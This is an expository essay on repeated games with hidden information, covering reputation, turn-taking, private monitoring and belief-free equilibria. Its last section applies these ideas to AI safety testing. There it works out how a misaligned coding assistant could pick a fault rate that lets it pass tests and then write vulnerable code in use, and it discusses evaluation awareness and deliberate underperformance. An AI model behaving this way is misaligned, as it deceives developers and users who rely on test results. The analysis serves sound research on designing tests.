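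In a longer game, this first move reveals the state to player 2. From then on player 2 plays right in state a and left in state b, and player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 does better by tossing a coin between top and bottom in every round, whatever the state, which earns 1/4 per round. Here u(p) = p(1 - p) is concave, so cav u(1/2) is also 1/4, and in the long run player 1 cannot do better than by ignoring its information.

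In a two-round game, if player 1 uses its knowledge at once, it gets 1/2 and then 0, an average of 1/4. If it tosses a coin in the first round and uses its knowledge in the second, it gets 1/4 and then 1/2, an average of 3/8, and no other strategy does better. With T rounds, tossing a coin in each round and using its knowledge only in the last earns an average of 1/4 + 1/(4T).

In the second example, the signs are reversed, so each 1 in the table becomes -1. Player 1 can now play bottom in state a and top in state b, and always get 0, the highest payoff in the table. Player 2 learns the state but can't use it to its advantage. If player 1 ignored its knowledge, it would lose 1/4 per round. The function u(p) = -p(1 - p) is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so the straight line joining its endpoints is at 0.

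The third example has three columns:

| | State a, left | State a, middle | State a, right | State b, left | State b, middle | State b, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | -2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | -2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 discloses the state, player 2 will play middle in state a and left in state b, and player 1 will get 0. Player 1 also gets 0 if it ignores the state, because player 2 can play right, where the payoffs of 2 and -2 cancel out.

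Partial disclosure is better for player 1 than full disclosure or none. In state a, player 1 picks top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4. In state b, it swaps these probabilities. It then plays that row in every round. If player 2 sees top, its belief in state a rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Player 1 then expects 3 per round if player 2 plays left and 1 if player 2 plays middle or right, so it gets at least 1. If player 2 sees bottom, its belief in state a falls to 1/4, and player 1 again gets at least 1.

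This is the best player 1 can do. In this game u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 - p) and |4p - 2|, so it has two peaks of height 1, at 1/4 and 3/4, with a dip to 0 between them. The line joining the peaks gives cav u(1/2) = 1.

| Example | Value of a single round | Long run, ignoring the state | Long run, disclosing the state | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
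| Signs reversed | 0 | -1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three columns | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first example, an informed player 1 who hides its knowledge behaves exactly like a player 1 who has none. Both toss a coin in every round, in both states, so even an observer who knew the state could not tell them apart. Their policies still differ, because the informed player would use what it knew if someone announced that the next round would be the last.

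### How quickly the advantage disappears

Player 1 can earn more than u at player 2's current belief only by letting its action depend on the state, which also changes player 2's belief. In his proof of the theorem, Renault shows that the average gap between player 1's action probabilities in the true state and the probabilities that player 2 expects equals the expected change in player 2's belief.

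Beliefs can't keep changing by large amounts. If we square each change in the probability of state a and add up the squares over the whole game, the expected total is at most p(1 - p), or 1/4 when the states are equally likely. After enough rounds, player 1 must therefore act almost as if it were ignoring the state.

This limit also tells us how fast the value of a game with T rounds approaches its long-run value. If M is the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs, and pₖ is the prior probability of state k, the value of the T-round game is at least cav u(p) and exceeds it by at most

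M × Σ √(pₖ(1 - pₖ)) / √T.

In the first example, this bound is 1/√T. Player 1's advantage over the long-run value of 1/4 is therefore at most 0.1 per round in a game of 100 rounds and at most 0.01 in a game of 10,000. The per-round value never rises as the game gets longer.

Sandomirskiy's *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (2012) notes that Shmuel Zamir found games in which the advantage shrinks this slowly. It can shrink even more slowly if there are infinitely many states and actions and the prior gives enough weight to very unlikely states.

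Player 2 has to know player 1's strategy to calculate its beliefs, but it can defend itself without this knowledge by using a method that David Blackwell published in 1956. In the first example, player 2 counts how often the players choose top and left, where it would lose 1 in state a, and how often they choose bottom and right, where it would lose 1 in state b. If player 1 plays top with frequency x, player 2 can play left with frequency 1 - x, so each outcome has frequency x(1 - x), which is at most 1/4. Blackwell's theorem implies that player 2 can keep both frequencies at or below about 1/4 in the long run even if it doesn't know x in advance.

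The theorem does not extend to games in which each player has private information, which may have no single long-run value. In an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee is -1/4, while the lowest average player 2 can hold player 1 to is 0. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) notes that a similar gap can appear with only one informed player if the players care about something other than their long-run average payoff.

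### Trading information through actions

Players whose interests don't conflict may want to disclose what they know, but only if they get something in return. *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) gives an example with two coins, each of which lands heads with probability 2/3. The coins are tossed once. Each player sees only the other's coin and repeatedly guesses their own. A correct guess is worth 1, but the players don't see their payoffs and can't talk.

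A player who always guesses heads expects 2/3 per round. A player can inform the other only by letting its own guesses depend on the other's coin, which means sometimes making the guess it thinks is less likely to be right. It will do this only if it expects useful information in return.

If the players know when the game will end, they disclose nothing and earn 2/3 each, because neither wants to be the last to disclose something. If the game has no end and the players are patient enough, they can share almost all their information. Rosenberg and colleagues proved that any pair of payoffs strictly between 2/3 and 1 is then possible in equilibrium. The players disclose most of their information early, then release small amounts to compensate each other for payoffs lost to wrong guesses.

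In the general version of this game, players may also receive private signals about their own states. Rosenberg and colleagues ask when a player can treat two such signals as one. Let P(m | l) be the probability that the other player has signal m when this player has signal l, and let u(a | l, m) be the payoff this player would expect from action a if it knew both signals. For every m and every pair of actions a and a′, we calculate

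P(m | l) × [u(a | l, m) - u(a′ | l, m)].

Two signals are equivalent if all these numbers for one signal are the same positive multiple of the corresponding numbers for the other.

Equivalent signals can lead to different beliefs. Suppose that player 1's guesses sometimes don't count and then earn it nothing, and that player 2 knows both whether they count and how the coin landed. After one signal, player 1 believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its guesses don't count. After another, it believes the chance is 40 per cent. After both signals, heads is twice as likely as tails if the guesses do count. Player 1's expected gains and losses are all a third smaller after the second signal than after the first, so the same strategy is best after both.

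Whatever the other player does, a player has a best reply that treats equivalent signals alike. So if both players ignore the differences between equivalent signals, neither can gain by starting to use them. Every equilibrium of the simpler game, in which players can't distinguish equivalent signals, is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game.

An analyst who merges equivalent signals may miss some equilibria of the original game, although every equilibrium they find is valid in it. A player who is indifferent between two actions can choose one after the first signal and the other after the second, and some equilibria may depend on this. In this setting, the loss matters less as players become more patient. If each player's information is valuable to the other, the equilibrium payoffs of the original and merged games approach the same set.

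### A reputation for fighting

So far, the hidden information has been about the state. A player may also have private information about what kind of player it is, and gain by acting like a different kind. In the standard example, from Reinhard Selten, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If a competitor enters, the store can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market.

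In the last town, the store has no reason to fight because there are no later competitors to deter. The competitor in the second-to-last town knows this, so it also expects the store to share the market, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. In theory, every competitor enters and the store never fights, although in practice we might expect it to fight early on to scare off the rest.

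Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, resolved this by adding a little uncertainty about the store. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store prefers to fight, even a store that doesn't may gain by fighting early competitors, because later ones will be more afraid to enter.

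Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a lower limit, valid in every Nash equilibrium, on what a patient player can earn in this way. We can derive it for the running hawk-dove game, with a prize of 6 and an injury cost of 8. One lasting player meets a series of newcomers, who each play once and can see all of the lasting player's past moves. The newcomers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the lasting player is committed, meaning that it always plays hawk. Otherwise it is an ordinary player with the usual payoffs.

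1. A newcomer is willing to play hawk only if it thinks the lasting player will play hawk with probability 3/4 or less.
2. Let μ be the newcomer's belief that the lasting player is committed. By Bayes' rule, seeing hawk changes this belief to μ divided by the probability that the newcomer gave to hawk.
3. If a newcomer fights, that probability was at most 3/4, so the fight multiplies the belief by at least 4/3.
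4. After 15 fights, the belief is at least 0.01 × (4/3)¹⁵, or 74.8 per cent. This is just below 3/4, so one more newcomer might fight. After 16 fights the belief is at least 99.8 per cent, and every later newcomer plays dove.

If the lasting player always plays hawk, newcomers can therefore fight it at most 16 times. This limit applies even if the fights aren't consecutive, because seeing hawk never lowers the belief between fights. It also holds whatever other kinds of player the newcomers consider possible, since the calculation uses only the total probability of hawk.

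A smaller initial suspicion allows more fights, but not many more. Eight multiplications by 4/3 come to almost exactly 10, so dividing the initial probability by ten adds only eight fights:

| Initial belief that the player always plays hawk | Most fights |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 24 |
| One in a million | 48 |

A fight costs the lasting player 1, and it earns 6 whenever a newcomer retreats. Suppose it values each encounter at δ times the one before, where δ is less than 1. The worst case is that all 16 fights come first. Its average payoff, weighted by δ, is then

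-(1 - δ¹⁶) + 6δ¹⁶ = 7δ¹⁶ - 1.

An ordinary player could always choose to play hawk in every encounter, so it must earn at least this much in any equilibrium:

| Value of the next encounter relative to this one (δ) | Lowest possible average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 2.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.96 |
| 0.999 | 5.89 |

As δ approaches 1, the limit approaches 6, which is what the lasting player would earn if it could publicly commit to one action forever. Economists call this the Stackelberg payoff. Without the 1 per cent doubt, there would also be an equilibrium in which every newcomer plays hawk and the lasting player always retreats and gets 0. The doubt rules out this equilibrium when the lasting player is patient.

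If newcomers expect even an ordinary player to play hawk, they retreat from the start, without needing to be convinced that the player is committed. Seeing hawk leaves the probability they assign to commitment at 1 per cent, because they expect hawk from both kinds of player. The ordinary player and the committed player are then interchangeable to newcomers, whose best reply to both is the same.

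Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, found that the long-run value in the Aumann-Maschler model is still cav u when a new uninformed player arrives each round, if each newcomer can see all past actions. If newcomers see past actions imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more than against a single lasting opponent.

### When a reputation cannot form

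An impatient player gains little from a reputation, because the early fights matter too much. In the hawk-dove example, the guaranteed payoff is higher than the 0.75 of the one-shot mixed equilibrium only if δ is above about 0.917.

The newcomers must also start with a probability above zero that the lasting player is committed. If that probability is zero, multiplying it by 4/3 leaves it at zero, however often they see hawk. A reputation also can't form if newcomers don't find out what happened in earlier encounters.

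The limit of 16 fights also depends on the newcomers playing only once. A newcomer retreats when the probability of hawk is above 3/4 because it cares only about the current encounter. An opponent who expects to meet the same player again might keep fighting at a loss, hoping that player will eventually give in.

Another difficulty is that when players move in turn, opponents may never see the behaviour that a player wants to be known for. A shop, for example, can show that it is honest only if somebody buys something. Levine and Fudenberg say they have to modify their result for such games, because different strategies of the lasting player can look the same to an observer. In hawk-dove, both players choose at once, so every encounter shows what the lasting player does.

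Suppose customers buy only if they think the shop is at least 50 per cent likely to treat them honestly. They think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is always honest, and expect it to cheat otherwise. Nobody buys, so nobody learns anything, and the belief stays at 1 per cent forever. A shop that would always cheat therefore has the same record as one that never would, because neither makes any sales.

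Customers who buy by mistake can help the shop build a reputation for honesty. Suppose one customer in 100 buys by accident and everyone hears how the shop behaved. Each honest sale then at least doubles the probability customers assign to the shop always being honest. Six such sales raise it from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent, and customers then start to buy on purpose. But six accidental sales take 600 customers on average, so the shop has to be far more patient than the player in the hawk-dove game, whose every action newcomers could see.

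## Repeated games in which players remember different things

When two players meet repeatedly, their shared history can distinguish them even if nothing else does. This history works like a role label, as long as both players remember the same events.

### Taking turns

Suppose two identical players repeat the running hawk-dove game without labels, and each sees the other's actions. Both follow the same policy, which is to play hawk with probability p until their actions differ, and from then on to play the opposite of their own last action. The first round in which one plays hawk and the other dove gives them roles, and they then take turns playing hawk. Each gets 6 and 0 in alternate rounds, or 3 on average, compared with 0.75 in the mixed equilibrium of a single round.

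Taking turns requires no patience, because every round is an equilibrium of the single game. A player whose turn it is to retreat would lose 1 by fighting, even if it cared only about the current round. The players could also average 3 by both playing dove every time, but then each could gain 3 by switching to hawk. Even the harshest possible punishment, which leaves the offender with 0 in every later round, deters only players who value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

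How hard the players fight in the rounds before their actions first differ depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. The table compares turn-taking with a convention in which the first player to be the only hawk stays the hawk forever. Payoffs are again averages weighted by δ, the value of each round relative to the one before.

| δ | Turn-taking: probability of hawk at first | Turn-taking: average payoff | First hawk keeps the role: probability of hawk at first | First hawk keeps the role: average payoff |
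|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.33 | 91% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.86 | 98% | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 43% | 2.99 | 99.8% | Less than 0.001 |

If the first hawk keeps the role, a player who yields once gives up every later prize. At δ = 0.9, the players take about 31 rounds on average to settle who is the hawk, and the fights use up almost everything they could have gained. If they take turns instead, the player who yields first waits only one round for the prize, so they settle their roles in about two rounds.

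### Finding a precedent

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players who have identical preferences and want to coordinate but have no common names for their actions. Until something in the history distinguishes two actions or two players, a strategy has to treat them alike.

For example, suppose two players each press one of several unmarked buttons and win if they press the same one. After each round, they see which buttons they pressed. With two buttons, players who choose at random match half the time. If they don't match, each can stay with its own button or switch to the other's. They have no way to tell who should switch, so they have to randomize again.

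With three buttons, the players match only a third of the time in the first round. If they miss, exactly one button remains that neither has pressed, and both can press it in the next round. They therefore always match by the second round, whereas players with two buttons do so only 75 per cent of the time. Once they have matched, they can keep pressing the same button.

Crawford and Haller found that, in some of their examples, optimal players sometimes choose dominated strategies early on, sacrificing some payoff in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

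Players in the hawk-dove game need some private randomness. Two copies of a deterministic program that saw only each other's actions would choose the same action in every round, so nothing in their history would distinguish them. The copies in Wei Dai's example avoided this because each received a different number.

People take turns in experiments, although simple learning models predict that they will keep repeating one of the two equilibria of the single game. In these models, a player learns which action has worked well or which action its opponent usually takes. Turn-taking is a policy for responding to the last round, so a player who compares only fixed actions won't discover it.

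People are less reliable at finding the best way to create a precedent. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when players had little information and the task was undemanding. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered it, and players didn't always use the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

### Private records of what happened

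In a game with private monitoring, each player sees only its own noisy signal of what the others did. The standard example is George Stigler's account of firms that secretly cut their prices. No firm sees its rivals' prices or sales, so each has to guess from its own sales whether a rival has cut its price.

Players who already have roles can keep taking turns under private monitoring, because they only need to remember whose turn it is. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, note that any fixed sequence of one-shot equilibria is an equilibrium of the repeated game, since nobody has to respond to what happened earlier.

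Settling the roles is harder. Suppose each player starts by playing hawk with probability 1/2 and receives a report of the other's action that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The errors are independent, and the payoffs don't reveal what the other player did. A player who played hawk and received a report of "dove" is 90 per cent sure that the actions differed, but only 81 per cent sure that they differed and the other player noticed. In 18 per cent of first rounds, one player thinks the roles are settled and the other doesn't.

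The players need a shared record to base their roles on. A pair of reports that both players saw would be enough, even if the reports were wrong.

Private monitoring also undermines threats. Suppose the players agree to share the prize by always playing dove, and to punish anyone who plays hawk. In the first round both play dove, but player 1 receives a report of "hawk". Player 1 expected player 2 to follow the agreement, so it concludes that the report is an error. It also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that player 2 received a report of "dove", just as it would if its own report had been correct.

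Player 1 therefore has the same beliefs about what player 2 remembers and will do, whichever report it receives. If one plan is strictly best after a report of "dove", the same plan is strictly best after a report of "hawk". Player 1 won't punish, player 2 can predict this, and the agreement to share collapses. A private report can trigger a punishment here only if the player who receives it is exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

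### Belief-free equilibria

In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used this indifference to construct equilibria for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Michele Piccione found similar equilibria. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski generalized the idea and called such equilibria belief-free.

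Let h₁ and h₂ be what players 1 and 2 remember, and let B(h₂) be the set of plans that are best for player 1 from now on if player 2 remembers h₂. An equilibrium is belief-free if, for every possible pair h₁ and h₂, the plan player 1 follows after h₁ belongs to B(h₂), and the same is true with the players reversed. Either player could then learn everything the other remembers and still have no reason to change its plan.

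We can construct such an equilibrium for the running hawk-dove game, with reports that are wrong 10 per cent of the time and δ = 0.9. Each player is either friendly or hostile, and both start friendly:

| | Friendly player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Dove | Hawk |
| After a report of "hawk" | Turns hostile with probability 1/6 | Turns friendly with probability 1/18 |
| After a report of "dove" | Stays friendly | Stays hostile |
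| Opponent's average payoff, whatever the opponent does | 2.625 | 0.125 |

Against a friendly opponent, a player gains 3 now by playing hawk instead of dove. But this raises the chance of a report of "hawk" from 10 to 90 per cent, which makes the opponent 13.3 percentage points more likely to turn hostile. The player would lose 22.5 in today's terms if the opponent turned hostile, so the expected loss is also 3. Against a hostile opponent, playing hawk loses 1 now but makes the opponent 4.4 percentage points more likely to turn friendly, which is also worth 1. Hawk and dove are therefore always equally good, and each player averages 2.625 when both start friendly.

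Suppose one player has just turned hostile after a report of "hawk", while another received a report of "dove" and is still friendly. They have the same payoffs and follow the same policy, and neither would lose anything by acting like the other. But the first plays hawk and the second plays dove because their memories differ.

Noisier reports make these plans less useful, because players get punished for things they didn't do. For players who are patient enough, the highest average payoff from such plans is 3 without errors, 2.625 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 2 at 20 per cent. At 30 per cent it falls to 0.75, the payoff of the one-shot mixed equilibrium. Ely and colleagues proved more generally that garbling the players' signals never adds to the payoffs that patient players can achieve in belief-free equilibria.

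Belief-free equilibria are also limited when monitoring is almost perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, they let patient players achieve nearly any payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. But in most other games that Ely and colleagues examine, players cannot achieve some of these payoffs, and in one example they can do no better than the only equilibrium of the game played once. In *Chicken in Prison*, Kandori (2006) introduced a looser version of the concept that can achieve higher payoffs in some games.

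### Small payoff shocks

In the hawk-dove example, a player has no positive reason to follow the plan in the table, because every policy, including always playing hawk, is a best reply to it. In practice, payoffs also vary slightly from day to day, and a player who is exactly indifferent could base its action on a small change in payoffs instead of on its memory.

Harsanyi used such private shocks to explain mixed equilibria in one-shot games. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied the same idea to the strategies of Ely and Välimäki in which players remember only the last round. They gave each player a new, independent shock in every round. For almost every distribution of shocks, no equilibrium with one-round memory comes close to the original behaviour as the shocks shrink. But if players can remember the whole history,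 every equilibrium in which they always randomize over all their actions can be approximated this way.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, proved more generally that when players move one at a time and memory is limited, only Markov equilibria can survive the shocks. In a Markov equilibrium, players ignore every past event that doesn't affect current or future payoffs.

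Their example is again the chain store, now with infinitely many towns. The store remembers everything, but each competitor sees only what happened in the previous town. Suppose the store gets 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if they share the market and -1 if the store fights, and it weights each town's payoff at 0.9 times the previous town's.

Without shocks, there is an equilibrium in which the store would fight half the time, which makes competitors indifferent between entering and staying out. If the store shared the market in the previous town, the next competitor enters with probability 0.56; otherwise, it stays out. Competitors expect the same response from the store in both cases, but they act differently because they have seen different things. This difference in entry makes the store willing to fight.

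Now give the store and every competitor a small private payoff shock each time they choose:

1. The next competitor will not see what happened before the current town. Earlier events therefore don't affect the store's future, and its shock almost always leaves it with one strictly best choice. The store ignores those events.
2. The current competitor knows this, so the previous town tells it nothing about how the store will respond. Its own shock settles whether it enters, and it ignores the previous town as well.
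3. Since no competitor reacts to past fights, the store gains nothing by fighting. If the shocks are small enough, it always shares the market, and every competitor enters.

In general, a player has a strict reason to act on a payoff-irrelevant event only if some later player will also act on it. That later player needs the same from someone who moves later still, and so on without end. If every player except perhaps one eventually forgets the event, this chain must stop, so nobody acts on the event.

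This is the best reason game theory offers for treating agents alike when they differ only in payoff-irrelevant memories. The test requires only that the equilibrium survive some sequence of shrinking shocks, so Bhaskar and colleagues aren't relying on an unusually harsh kind of noise. Calling the previous town's outcome part of the current "state" doesn't change the result, because behaviour that depends on that outcome still fails the test as long as neither payoffs nor shocks depend on it.

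The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that players don't move at the same time. When players move simultaneously, each can have a reason to act on an event because the other will. Bhaskar and colleagues describe an equilibrium in a simultaneous-move version of the chain-store game in which the competitor stays out and the store fights as long as the same thing happened last time. If the store is patient enough, every choice is strictly best, so small shocks don't change it.

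Turn-taking in hawk-dove is robust for the same reason. Either player would lose by acting out of turn, and small shocks can't outweigh that loss. The test therefore rules out some uses of memory, but role labels can still matter, even though whose turn it is doesn't change the payoff table.

Memory can also matter when signals are unclear, even if players move in turn. In another example from Bhaskar and colleagues, each player can pay 1 to give the previous player 2, and sees only how many of the last two players paid. Each player pays if that number is two and refuses otherwise. A player who sees "one" may believe that the most recent player refused. If so, the next player will see at most one payment and refuse regardless of what this player does, so refusing is strictly best. In this equilibrium, players can keep paying forever, and small shocks don't disturb it. If players could see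 each of the last two choices separately, the theorem would apply and nobody would pay.

The theorem also assumes that shocks are independent from one round to the next and that players can't tell their successors what they remember. If a shock lasted, a past action could reveal something about current payoffs, so remembering it would matter. Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that communication would give players reliable access to the distant past. A firm's owner, for instance, has an incentive to tell a buyer whichever history makes the firm look most valuable.

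Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. In the hawk-dove example, a mutant with any other policy earns exactly as much against the established population as everyone else does, so selection doesn't remove the mutant while it is rare.

### Watching other players' contests

Animals may also remember contests they took no part in. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports that researchers have seen bystanders watch fights in species from Siamese fighting fish to nightingales. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, added such bystanders to the hawk-dove game. He found that natural selection favours some eavesdropping whenever the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize, and that this eavesdropping makes escalated fights more common.

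The running game shows how this can happen. Suppose some animals always play hawk and others always play dove. Eavesdroppers know whether their current opponent won its last contest, and play dove against a winner and hawk against a loser. Two hawks, or two doves, are equally likely to win. In the equilibrium with all three kinds of animal, each kind earns the same:

| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
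|---|---|---|
| Animals that always play hawk | 75% | 75% |
| Animals that always play dove | 25% | 3.6% |
| Eavesdroppers | None | 21.4% |
| Encounters with a fight | 56% | 72% |
| Average payoff | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Eavesdroppers mostly replace doves, and they attack about half the opponents they meet. They also make winning more valuable, because they yield to animals that won their last contest and attack those that lost. Fighting continues indefinitely because every animal has a record to protect, whereas newcomers in the earlier reputation example eventually stopped fighting.

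Eavesdroppers avoid some fights by yielding to recent winners. Animals choose hawk about 86 per cent of the time in this equilibrium, so they would fight in 73 per cent of encounters if their choices were unrelated. They actually fight in 72 per cent, so the extra aggression adds more fights than yielding to winners prevents. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* found the same two effects in a model that also allows contestants to be related. Eavesdropping generally made fights more frequent there too, but when contestants were closely related, doves took over the population and nobody fought.

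## When an AI system's behaviour in tests stands for its behaviour in use

Players who follow the same policy can act differently because they remember different things. Similarly, an AI system released with the same policy its developers tested may act differently in use because it observes different things, just as the two copies of Wei Dai's program received different numbers. Test results therefore apply to the system in use only to the extent that its observations match those in the tests.

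### Matching what the system observes

An observation here includes everything the system can base its action on, such as the request, the instructions that come with it, the available tools and anything it remembers. Let P(o) be the probability of observation o in a test, Q(o) its probability in use, and f(o) the probability that the system commits some fault after observing o. The fault rate is then Σ P(o)f(o) in tests and Σ Q(o)f(o) in use. These rates are equal for every policy and every kind of fault if P and Q are identical. Any difference between P and Q makes the rates differ for some policy, such as one that commits the fault on exactly those observations that are more common in use.

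The total variation distance measures how far P and Q differ:

d = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|.

For a fixed policy, the rate of any behaviour in use is within d of its rate in tests, because f(o) is always between 0 and 1. The earlier agent plays hawk on red cards and dove on blue ones. If all the cards are red in tests and one in 100 is blue in use, d is 0.01. The agent plays hawk every time in tests and 99 per cent of the time in use, so the rate changes by 0.01, the most the bound allows.

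A small distance d gives only weak assurance about rare harms, because d may still be far larger than the acceptable rate of harm. Suppose developers will accept one serious fault per million uses. If d is 0.001, a system that never commits such a fault in tests could still commit one in every 1,000 uses. A limit on ratios would give more assurance, because if no observation is more than twice as likely in use as in tests, no fault is more than twice as frequent in use. But this condition fails if any observation that never occurs in tests can occur in use.

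Developers also have to estimate the fault rate from a limited number of tests. After 1,000 independent tests without a fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate in tests is at most about 0.3 per cent. Adding d gives the limit for use:

| Distance between tests and use (d) | Highest fault rate in use | Faults in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 40 |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 130 |
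| 0.1 | 10.3% | 1,030 |

Even if d were zero, they would need about three million tests without a fault to support a limit of one in a million.

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is in a test, gives a lower bound on d. If an episode is equally likely to come from testing or from use, nobody who sees it can tell which with probability above (1 + d)/2. So if a system is right 80 per cent of the time, d is at least 0.6. It is much harder to show that d is small. When d is 0.001, even the best possible judge is right only 50.05 per cent of the time, and experimenters would need several million episodes to distinguish this from guessing.

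### Passing 1,000 tests

The bound takes the policy as given, but a system that benefits from being used may have a policy that takes the tests into account. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) worked through an example in which a company runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant that it plans to use 10,000 times. The assistant can write secure code or commit a fault by writing vulnerable code. The company releases it only if it commits no faults in the tests.

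The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write vulnerable code once in use. An aligned assistant never writes vulnerable code in use. The analysis requires only that the assistant behave as if it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it has real desires.

In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant commits faults at a fixed rate of 1 per cent. Its chance of passing every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so passing lowers the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. This reassuring figure depends heavily on the assumed rate:

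| Fixed fault rate if misaligned | Chance of passing if misaligned | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned | Faults in 10,000 uses if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 48% | 1 |

A strategic assistant would choose its fault rate with the tests in mind. Suppose the company has made tests and use indistinguishable. All 11,000 episodes then belong to one information set, so the assistant must use the same fault rate p in each. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the assistant cannot remember in use that it has already taken the tests. If each fault in use is worth 1 to a misaligned assistant, while secure code and failing the tests are both worth 0, it does best to maximize

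(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p,

which gives p = 1/1,001. It passes 37 per cent of the time and then commits about 10 faults in 10,000 uses. The tests catch most misaligned assistants and restrain the rest.

If the company increased the number of tests to 10,000, an assistant with a fixed fault rate of 0.1 per cent would almost certainly fail. A strategic assistant would cut its fault rate to about 1 in 10,000 and still pass 37 per cent of the time. The extra tests would therefore reduce its fault rate without making it more likely to fail.

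This balance depends on what a misaligned assistant gains or loses by writing secure code in use. Kovařík and colleagues' general formula gives these results for 1,000 tests:

| Value of writing secure code in use | Fault rate | Chance of passing | Faults in 10,000 uses after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |
| -0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

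A long enough series of tests will almost certainly catch the assistant if writing secure code is even slightly worse for it than failing the tests, and will make it behave perfectly if writing secure code is slightly better for it than failing.

Now suppose the assistant can always tell tests from use. Its fault rate can then differ between the two, and a misaligned assistant writes secure code in every test. Passing the tests therefore leaves the chance of misalignment at 50 per cent, and all 10,000 uses may contain a fault. The distance d is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. As Kovařík and colleagues note, tests can still show that such a system has a particular ability, but a poor result doesn't show that it lacks that ability, because it may have underperformed on purpose.

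All these versions assume that the company recognises every fault and that an aligned assistant never makes one. If an aligned assistant made an honest mistake once in 1,000 episodes, the company would reject it 63 per cent of the time. Tests also can't catch or deter faults that the company doesn't recognise.

### What the developer can commit to

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) asked how a developer should respond to test results if the developer can also benefit from a misaligned system. The developer gains G if the system behaves well in use and loses 1 if it misbehaves. A misaligned system gains R by misbehaving in use and loses 1 by behaving well. Both get 0 if the developer doesn't release the system.

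For example, suppose G and R are both 4 and the system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned system is willing to behave well up to 80 per cent of the time, because beyond that it would rather not be in use. At 80 per cent, the developer would average 3 from it, which is better than rejecting it. If the developer commits to releasing any system that behaves well in nearly 80 per cent of a long series of tests, a misaligned system will behave just well enough to pass. The developer's average payoff is then close to 3.5, because it gets 4 from aligned systems and about 3 from misaligned ones.

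This arrangement fails without a commitment. If the developer expected to gain by releasing a system it knew to be misaligned, it would do so whatever the tests showed, so the system would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, the developer can therefore do no better than by releasing only aligned systems, which is worth 2.

A developer could also let the system remember its tests but keep it uncertain about how many there will be. This works as well as imperfect recall if the developer makes a commitment, but otherwise the tests are useless. At the last point when release is possible, a misaligned system knows no more tests can follow, so it misbehaves if it gets the chance. The developer can predict this, and so releases the system at that point only if the developer would have done so without any tests. The same reasoning applies to earlier points.

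The developer's best average payoffs, with as many tests as it needs, are:

| | Developer can commit to a rule | Developer can't commit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and use look the same | 3.5 | 2 |
| The system remembers its tests, but their number is random | 3.5 | 1.5 |

### Tests that the system partly recognises

A system may be able to tell tests from use only some of the time. Suppose some episodes contain a conclusive clue and the rest contain none. We can apply Chen and colleagues' formula for this case to the coding assistant, with 1,000 tests and secure code worth 0:

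| What the assistant recognises | Chance that a misaligned one passes | Faults in 10,000 uses after passing | Effect of more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | Fewer faults |
| 90% of tests | 37% | 100 | Fewer faults |
| 0.1% of uses | 100% | 10 | None |
| 1% of uses | 100% | 100 | None |
| Everything | 100% | 10,000 | None |

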